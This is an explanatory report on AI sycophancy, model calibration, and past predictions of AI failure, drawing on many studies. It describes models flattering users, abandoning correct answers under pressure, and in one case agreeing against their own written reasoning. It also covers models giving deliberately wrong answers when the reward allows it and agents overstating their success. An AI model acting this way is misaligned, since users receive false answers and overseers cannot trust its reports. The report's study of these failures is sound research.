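Sycophancy comes mostly from training. Developers have made models both more and less sycophantic by retraining them. In April 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, then reversed the change within a week. Part of the cause is that people rate agreeable answers higher, so models that learn from those ratings learn to agree. But some sycophancy appears before a model has learned from any ratings.

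### From a rater's taste to a model's habit

People cannot rate every answer a model produces during training. Developers therefore collect a sample of ratings and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model scores the main model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to give those answers higher scores.

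In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

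The researchers then examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which fitted the user's beliefs better. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But the effect was small, as no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

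The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 common misconceptions, each paired with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. It scored that answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had picked the most convincing of 4,096 attempts at each agreeable answer, so these figures show how the reward model scored unusually persuasive answers, not how often it favored agreeable answers in training.

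Evidence for the last step was mixed. Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Claude 2 trained against the reward model, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began.

### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why training can either increase or reduce sycophancy. Training against a reward model gives more weight to answers that score well. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. If training doubles the weight of agreeing answers relative to corrections, agreement rises to 33% (0.4 out of 1.2). If it quadruples their weight, agreement rises to 50%. Doubling the weight would raise agreement only from 1% to about 2%, so the effect is small when a model already gives the correct fact almost every time. If the reward favours corrections, the same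 process reduces agreement.

To test whether real reward models favor agreement, the researchers took each question and had the models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

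Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points whenever a model agrees with a false claim. They calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from adding sycophancy but did not train a model with it. The method also needs software that can reliably detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer only implies it.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that raters' answers to "which response is better?" inevitably mix agreeableness with quality, and that collecting more such answers cannot separate the two. If so, sycophancy would last as long as developers relied on these comparisons alone. That would still be a limit of the training method, not the architecture, and developers can combine ratings with other rewards.

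### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest public account of such a combination going wrong. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT began to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

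A thumbs-up comes from the user who wrote the message being answered. Shapira and colleagues suspect that these users will reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they may believe the mistake in their own message. The researchers have not tested this, though OpenAI's experience is consistent with it.

OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the new version, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well.

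The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which it says mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found changes that could have contributed to the flattery. OpenAI itself mainly blames training.

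Nobody could have redesigned and pretrained a model in that time. OpenAI went back to weights it already had, which strongly suggests that the sudden increase came from the update's post-training. The reversal doesn't show that the older version was free of sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described that version only as having "more balanced behavior".

### What base models already do

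Comparing base models with their post-trained versions can help isolate the cause, but early comparisons gave conflicting results. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models already echoed a user's stated opinion, and that training on ratings neither increased nor removed this tendency. A year later, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of those tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

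Yao and colleagues argue that such studies measured different behaviours. An employee might ask the benefits chatbot, "My manager says I get fifteen days for adoption travel. Is that right?" when the correct figure is ten. Here the question itself contains the error. In another conversation, the chatbot correctly answers "ten" and the employee then objects. A model can be vulnerable to one of these and not the other.

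The researchers tested 13 versions of open models from five families, using multiple-choice questions. Every base model leaned towards an answer suggested in the question. A suggestion from a professor of the subject had more influence than one from a stranger who is almost always wrong. Models probably learn this in pretraining, since answers in ordinary text often agree with a claim just before them. Some deference to experts is sensible, but even the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which recommends nothing, had at least half as much influence as the professor's opinion.

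The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user wrote only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. The post-trained models gave up more than half of their low-confidence correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. When the user named a wrong alternative, post-trained models switched to it in 61–100% of cases overall, and several switched almost as often when their confidence had been high. But Qwen2.5 switched on only about a quarter of its highest-confidence answers, so post-training doesn't have to produce a model that gives in regardless of its confidence.

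Most of these models had 7 to 8 billion weights, and they answered with a letter without reasoning first. The results may not carry over to large models that reason.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three fully open models through post-training, first on written examples and then on ratings. The table shows the average results for the three models. Higher figures mean more sycophancy, and in the test of opinions 50% is neutral.

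| Behaviour | Base model | After written examples | After ratings | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under pressure | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates the user or avoids challenging them when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in validation came from the written examples. Training on ratings raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Training also used 7 to 43 times as many written examples as rated ones.

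Ratings may still have had an indirect influence, because many of the examples were written by other AI models that had learned from ratings. Yang and colleagues could not measure this influence. The base models' high score for dropping correct answers also seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, but the two tests applied different kinds of pressure. Yang and colleagues' simulated user offered arguments and citations, so a base model may have changed its answer to match a claim in its input, rather than in response to an objection without supporting arguments.

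The largest of these studies, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 lines of development. The researchers supplied the assistant's first verdict on a moral question, such as whether it was wrong to put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and then had a user disagree. Models in most lines already gave in to the user before post-training, which typically raised or lowered the rate of giving in by about 11 points.

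One of their results shows how a developer's choices can shape even a base model's behaviour. Late in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B, its developers began adding text that resembled instructions and answers. Before then, a user's disagreement raised the rate at which the model changed its verdict by 24 percentage points. Within 2,000 training steps of the addition, the increase was 59 points, though the architecture had not changed.

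Huang and Cai also found that post-training largely determines which questions a model gives way on. Two products built on the same base model can therefore have similar average scores but give way on different questions.

### Reducing sycophancy without a new architecture

Anthropic used software to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to results quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic then used new training data on relationship guidance for Claude Opus 4.7. Its sycophancy rate on that subject was half that of Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. The two models may differ in other ways, so the new data may not account for all of the improvement. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product.

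Researchers can also adjust the numbers a trained model computes as it runs. They record these numbers when the model agrees with a user and when it disagrees, then calculate the average difference. Adding that difference should make the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it should make it less so. When Yang and colleagues tried this on 20 test questions, adding the difference raised one small model's sycophancy score from 23 to about 50 out of 100, and subtracting it lowered the score to 17. In another model, subtracting it reduced sycophancy but adding it had almost no effect.

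The adjustment can work even if it wasn't designed for sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) made two models behave more like a critical character, such as a sceptic or a judge. The best role worked 68% as well as an adjustment designed for sycophancy on one model and 98% as well on the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers can also apply such adjustments during training, so that the model does not need to learn the unwanted trait.

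These experiments show that sycophancy can change while the architecture stays the same, but they don't show where it came from. A single adjustment may also miss part of the problem. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) examines three types of sycophancy that produced very similar text but had clearly different signals inside the model.

A product builder who rents a model usually cannot change those signals but can change the system prompt. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which telling the model not to simply agree reduced replies that went along with a user's delusions by 73.8%. For the benefits chatbot, a more specific instruction might work better, such as one to keep to the figure in the handbook unless the employee supplies a newer document.

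### How often current models give way

Rates of sycophancy vary widely by model and subject. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested whether users could talk models into wrong answers about images. After a single message, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a sycophantic answer about 40% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash about 17%. Claude's rate was 72% on a set of medical images but only 1% on a test about social stereotypes, so an average would be of little use to a hospital.

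Endorsing a bad personal decision is harder to measure, because there is often no agreed right answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which *Science* published in March 2026, compared models' advice with people's. Lee (2026) collects the main figures in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*. People approved of the asker's actions 39% of the time, and the 11 models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also tested the models on about 2,000 Reddit stories in which most commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of harmful or illegal acts, such as forging documents.

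Forum users may be harsher than a fair judge would be, and they read only one side of each story. The models' approval is harder to defend in clearer cases, such as lying and forgery.

### Long conversations

Most sycophancy tests stop after one or two objections. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to play a user who was wrong, never gave in, and made a new argument each time. The conversations lasted up to 25 turns. Half began with a question that contained a false claim, and half with one that relied on a stereotype. The table shows the share of conversations in which the model ended up asserting the false claim or stereotype itself.

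| Model | False claim, by turn 5 | False claim, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

In 2% to 8% of the false-claim conversations, the model's first reply already failed to give the correct position, so not every failure was sycophancy. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was also one of the models tested, and a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with only 88%. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, but the figures are already high by turn 5. Tang and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

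Few of these failures come from a lack of knowledge. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and held to this until turn 12. Its written-out reasoning then described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a note correcting the claim, but its reply agreed with the user and left out the note. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the right position in 50–89% of the failures they analysed. More reasoning alone may therefore help little if training has taught the model to please the user in its final answer.

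Emotional appeals weakened the models' positions more often than other tactics did. An employee who has already booked flights and is upset about losing five days' leave may sway the benefits chatbot more than one who argues about the wording of the clause. Showing the clause beside every answer would help, as it would with poor calibration.

### Why a fixable failure may persist

People like sycophantic answers. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that participants rated a sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict they had discussed. Lee reports that the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50% on one exploratory measure.

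Hall and Hart found a similar conflict between what people enjoy and what helps them, according to Lee's article. They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, or a popular chatbot with its ordinary settings. People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more and were more eager to use it again, but those who used the challenging one wrote longer replies and felt they had learned more. The popular chatbot had much the same effect as the affirming one.

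A developer that competes for users therefore has a commercial reason to leave some sycophancy in. Yang and colleagues point out that developers tend to benefit from the extra engagement, while users bear most of the risk. Satisfaction scores can hide the problem, just as tests can reward guessing. Unlike the developer of a consumer app, an employer gains nothing when employees enjoy a wrong answer about their leave. It should be wary of a contract that measures the chatbot's success by thumbs-up ratings or time spent chatting.

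Developers can also overcorrect. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had increased slightly. The same model gave way in 74 of Tang and colleagues' 100 long conversations about false claims, so a model can become slightly more discouraging and still yield to a persistent user.

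Stubbornness is another risk. Yao and colleagues found that post-training makes models hold their answers more firmly, whether right or wrong. The employee who objects is sometimes right, perhaps because the handbook changed last week and nobody has updated the chatbot's copy. A chatbot that never changed its answer would keep repeating the old figure. A better reply would quote the clause and its date, and offer to pass the question to the benefits office.

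## Can a model be made to know how likely it is to be right?

Training can bring a model's confidence close to its accuracy, at least on the kinds of question it was trained on. In one 2025 experiment, changing what the model was rewarded for cut the average gap between the two from 37 percentage points to 3, with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar subjects, and leading models still greatly overestimate their chances of success on long tasks.

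### What calibration measures

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right about as often as its confidence implies. The employer could test this by having the benefits chatbot state its confidence in each of 200 answers, then checking them all against the handbook.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% | 15 points |
| 70% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 5 points |
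| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each row weighted by its number of answers:

(100 × 15 + 60 × 5 + 40 × 5) / 200 = 10 percentage points

The result depends on how the tester groups the answers. If the employer put all 200 in one group, average confidence would be 76% and accuracy 68%. The gap would be only 8 points because underconfidence in the last row would cancel some of the overconfidence in the others.

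A model's accuracy doesn't determine how well calibrated it is. A model that picks at random among four options and always states 25% confidence is right about a quarter of the time, so its calibration error is about zero. OpenAI's o3 was accurate but badly calibrated when Scale, an AI data company, tested it on easy maths problems in April 2025. It got 96.7% of them right but stated an average confidence of only 84%. OpenAI's o4-mini was just as accurate and stated an average confidence of 99%.

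Confidence is most useful when it separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The random guesser scores 50%. If confidence ranks answers well, a product builder can use it even when the percentages are wrong, for example by sending the least confident tenth of answers to the benefits office.

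### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Software can read the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer. It can ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. Or it can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

These readings can differ a lot. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on questions from US medical exams. The models stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong, nearly always in multiples of five. Their token probabilities were also high, but fell below 80% more often when the answer was wrong.

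Many developers don't let product builders see token probabilities. The probabilities also become less informative when a model reasons before answering. Once the model has written "so the entitlement is ten days" in its reasoning, "ten" will get a very high probability in the answer, even if the reasoning was faulty.

Checking whether a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly requires no special access to the model, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one. This check also misses any error the model repeats every time, as some small models did when they miscounted a list of apples.

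A model that states its confidence poorly may still have information about how likely it is to be right. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* suggests that part of the problem may be that models fail to communicate their uncertainty. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tested whether models could act on their confidence, rather than asking them to report it. It found limited but growing evidence that leading models released since early 2024 can do this.

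### What post-training did to GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's calibration, or how closely its confidence matched its accuracy, before and after post-training. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model was "highly calibrated", but post-training reduced its calibration significantly. The comparison measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to options A to D, so it did not test confidence stated in words.

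Pretraining tends to make a model calibrated, but rewarding it for correct answers can work against this. Suppose the right answer is "ten" with a probability of 60% and "five" with a probability of 40%. A model that answers in those proportions is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always answers "ten" is right 60% of the time. Training to maximise average reward therefore pushes the probability the model gives to "ten" towards 100%, even though it is right only 60% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this concentration on single answers, but OpenAI's report does not establish that it caused GPT-4's loss of calibration.

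*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings were better calibrated when they stated their confidence in words than when it was measured from token probabilities, the probabilities a model assigns to the pieces of text it produces. Damani and colleagues also found that a base model's stated confidence can be very poorly calibrated. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between the open model Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence and its actual accuracy was 53 percentage points.

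The researchers then rewarded the model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose to 63%. Its calibration error on these questions fell to 37 points, but that is the error it would have at this accuracy if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer. Its AUROC was 50%, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On six tests of other kinds, its calibration error rose from 40 points to 46.

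Some of the damage may be reversible without retraining. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using the base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version.

### Why a squared-error reward favours honesty

The usual reward is one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues had the model also state its confidence, from 0 to 1, and subtracted a penalty from the reward. The penalty is the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

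If the real chance of being right is *p*, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The model's stated confidence affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 if the model states 60%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

The point for a right answer is essential because, with the penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing. With the point included, a model that honestly states its chance *p* of being right scores *p*² on average, so it scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

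The size of the penalty relative to the point for correctness also matters. If the penalty counted double, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success would earn −0.12 on average (0.3 − 2 × 0.21), while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that the squared-error reward avoids this problem only if the penalty counts no more than the point for correctness. They also found that models trained on real question sets sometimes learn to answer wrongly on purpose when the reward allows it.

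Tan and colleagues designed other safe rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. Models trained with them tended to err in the direction that was punished less, so a developer has some choice over which way a model errs.

### What the new reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on either the multi-paragraph questions or maths, with and without the penalty. In the table, "new subjects" are tests that differed from the training questions, and calibration errors are in percentage points.

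| Training | Accuracy, practised subject | Calibration error, practised subject | Accuracy, new subjects | Calibration error, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph questions, correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Paragraph questions, with penalty | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 26 | 52.5% | 49 |
| Maths, with penalty | 72.7% | 10 | 50.9% | 25 |

The penalty lowered accuracy by less than one point on practised subjects. On new subjects it roughly halved the calibration error, to 21 or 25 points, which is still large. A third version of the maths model was first trained on 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty. Its calibration error on new subjects fell to 18 points, but its accuracy there dropped to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

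Instructing the model helped much less than changing its training reward. When the researchers told the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on the paragraph questions fell only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 9 points even without that analysis. A product builder therefore shouldn't expect a line in the system prompt to be as effective as training.

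The builder can instead train a second model to predict whether the first one's answers are right. In the same experiment, this reduced the error to 7 points on the paragraph questions and 24 on new subjects. The training requires only past questions, answers and a record of which answers were right, but running two models costs more.

Newer work, such as *RL-ARC* (2026), is refining the method by also using the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning. But no published result here shows calibration carrying over fully to new subjects. This weakness will probably last wherever a product's questions differ from those in training, such as questions about an employer's private handbook, although the employer can supply checked answers of its own.

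### How well calibrated are leading models?

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, requires models to state their confidence. Its calibration error is calculated by squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than in the worked example. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that models had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10% when the test first appeared. By late 2026, the most accurate entry on its leaderboard got 54.8% of the questions right, with a calibration error of 39 points.

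That improvement could have come just from models answering more questions correctly, so it does not show that they have become better at judging themselves. A model that always claimed 94% confidence would have an error of 84 points if it got 10% right, but only 39 if it got 55% right. The models in the next two entries both got about 46% right, but one had an error of 20 points and the other 51. Some developers have evidently done much better than others with similarly knowledgeable models, which suggests that training or settings cause the difference.

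The same models can look far better on an easier test. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and averaged the squared gap between confidence and outcome. A perfect score is zero, and guessing at random with 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103, while five models did worse than random guessing. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the same two models had calibration errors of 46 and 50 points, according to Scale's February 2026 figures in the wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

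One volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105 on ConfidenceBench. The score also rewards correct answers, and the volunteer got only 70.5% right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini. To score so close to Gemini, the volunteer must have been better at judging how likely each answer was to be right, though one person is a small sample.

The difference between the two tests fits a pattern that psychologists have found in people. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. This happens when confidence changes too little with difficulty. If accuracy falls from 95% on easy questions to 50% on hard ones, while confidence falls only from 90% to 75%, a model goes from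 slightly underconfident to very overconfident. A vendor's calibration figure therefore applies only to questions of similar difficulty to those in its test.

Newer models also differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that on questions it researched with tools, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5's confidence was close to its accuracy in the standard version of the test, and mildly too high when the relevant evidence was harder to find. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

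### Questions without a settled answer

A model can be well calibrated even when the answer is uncertain. Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and minimum age, and asked them to guess the age at death and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Nobody can know the answer for one person, but US government life tables give the true odds. Five models sold as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 3.7 points, compared with 15 for six ordinary chat models, even though the two groups' guesses were almost equally good. Both groups could have used the same kind of public statistics, so the reasoning models probably made better use of them.

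Advice on how to approach a difficult manager is different, because people have no agreed way to score the answers. If the chatbot states 80% confidence in such advice, training with the squared-error reward can't improve that figure and a tester can't check it. This limitation lasts until people agree on a way to score the advice.

### Judging its own performance

People usually learn something about their ability from attempting a task. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people and chatbots estimated their own scores before and after several tasks. When the task was to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches, Google's Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 right. It got fewer than one right on average, but afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. People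 were overconfident too, but they adjusted their estimates after the task. Anthropic's Sonnet tended to be less overconfident than the other chatbots, and all the chatbots tested are now old.

Newer AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, still overestimate how likely their work is to be right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult software repairs. A second copy of the same model then reviewed each finished repair and estimated the chance that it worked.

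| Model | Average estimate | Repairs that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Reviewers that had seen the finished repair were slightly worse at telling successes from failures than those that had seen only the task, perhaps because a plausible repair made them more confident, but the difference was too small to be certain. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs cut the calibration error from 42 points to 30 for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

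For GPT, the bug hunt lowered estimates for good and bad repairs by almost the same amount. Simple recalibration, which uses past results to make each stated confidence more realistic, cut the error to 1 point. But GPT's AUROC, which measures how well its estimates separate good repairs from bad ones, was only 58%, where 50% is chance. Most of the corrected estimates would therefore be near 35%, making them accurate on average but little help in deciding which repairs to check.

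A model's confidence can also be a poor guide while it is still working. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), an agent halfway through long web searches stated an average confidence of 77% but succeeded 31% of the time. Two other ways of asking for its confidence also predicted failure poorly until near the end. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that called its work "in strong state" when its score was about 17, while the standard method it was meant to improve scored 3,395.

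A model can be better at ranking problems by how likely it is to solve them than at estimating the probabilities themselves. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose unsolved geometry problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 that turned out to be clear and still open, its average estimate was 62%. It solved nine (10%), which is remarkable for open problems but far fewer than the 54 its estimates implied. The model may be less overconfident about problems in general, because choosing problems with high estimates favors those it has overestimated. Its success rate was higher on the problems it rated most solvable. It solved four of the 17 it rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70. Its AUROC, roughly the chance that a problem it solved had a higher estimate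 than one it didn't, was 71%, where 50% would be no better than guessing.

Overconfidence on long tasks is probably fixable, since an agent that succeeds 31% of the time could learn to report a 31% chance of success. Training for this is harder than for short questions, because each long task yields only one final result. Many different steps can also lead to a correct result, so *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the agent's confidence at every step as its chance of eventual success.

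Predicting early on which tasks an agent will fail may remain difficult for longer. Halfway through a search, the agent may not yet have found the evidence that would settle the question, and no reward can make it report evidence it has not found. Instead of relying on the agent's estimate, a buyer can limit the damage by setting checks that the work must pass along the way, such as a software test or a comparison with a known result.

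## Which predictions that AI would keep failing were overtaken by later models?

Later models overtook most predictions that AI would keep failing a particular question or task, often within a year or two. Predictions that AI would remain unreliable have held up better, including the prediction that nobody would find a robust solution to hallucination, which still holds. Forecasters often made both kinds of prediction at once, so they and their critics still disagree about who was right.

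### Fifteen prompts and three models

In January 2020 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, published a set of prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 could not complete sensibly. When a prompt described someone adding a trophy to two already on a table, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It completed another prompt, about the language spoken fluently by someone who grew up on the Greek island of Mykonos, with "Creole". Marcus concluded that huge amounts of data and computing had produced only superficial knowledge, and that it was time to consider other approaches.

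Scott Alexander tried nine of these prompts on a later version of GPT-3 in 2022. By his count in *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, it got between five and seven right, including the ones about trophies and Mykonos. The total depends on how one marks answers such as "Spanish" for the language spoken fluently by someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey. Marcus wanted a deduction, but the model was continuing a piece of text, and Alexander argued that Spanish was the likelier continuation because Americans seldom tell each other they are fluent in English. When he asked for the probable first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered English.

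By then Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had published new failures by the original GPT-3. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 wrote that the person died. In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half. Alexander gave six of these prompts to the later version and scored it 4.5 out of 6. In its answers, the drinker survived, and the solution for the table was to remove its legs. In a 2023 rerun of all 15 prompts, GPT-4 answered every one correctly.

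Alexander credited the improvement mainly to size. But the later GPT-3 was InstructGPT, which OpenAI had also trained further on human ratings, so his comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from size and how much from the extra training.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, his reply that year, Marcus accepted that individual examples get fixed. He argued that general problems remained, such as with physical reasoning and keeping track of objects, because the models still had no working picture of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of the same kinds if they had a day's access to GPT-4.

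Davis also noticed that Alexander had retested only prompts that the old model had failed, so Alexander could not have found any that only the new model failed. When Davis went through the pair's full set of questions, he found some of these new failures and a much smaller improvement. Retesting only failures can show an improvement even when there is none. Suppose a model answers at random and gets 50 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. If the same model answers the other 50 again, it will get about 25 right.

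### Had the models seen the questions before?

Another possible explanation for the passes is contamination, meaning that the test questions or their answers were in the training data. When GPT-4 came out, Marcus's prompts had been public for up to three years. Marcus and Davis had even published a solution to the dining-table problem, which was to take off the legs or turn the table on its side. Developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a model worked out such an answer or repeated it from that data.

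Testers can change a question to check whether a model has just memorised the answer. Alexander paired each of the nine GPT-2 prompts with a similar one of his own and found no sign that OpenAI had simply added the published examples. In 2023 someone reworded a couple of the prompts for GPT-4, which did just as well. *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models* reproduces a more careful test, in which researchers rewrote a standard false-belief puzzle so that the story did not exist on the web. To solve it, a model has to realise that Alice will look for a file in its original folder because she doesn't know that it has moved. GPT-4 and ChatGPT got this right, while an older OpenAI model sent Alice to the new folder.

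Contamination therefore can't explain all of the progress. It is still a good reason to give little weight to a correct answer to any question that has been on the web for years, as the "strawberry" and "cranberry" episode showed.

### The bet on pictures

Alexander made a similar forecast about image generators in June 2022. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 tended to draw the right things in the wrong relation to each other. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander guessed that a few months of research would fix most such errors. A reader called Vitor thought the problem was much more fundamental, because a system could not follow such instructions without an internal model of the world.

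They bet $100 on how well the best image generator available on 1 June 2025 would follow five prompts, producing ten images for each. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each had at least one image that was right in every detail. Besides the astronaut and fox, the prompts included a llama with a bell on its tail and a stained-glass scene in which a raven carries a key.

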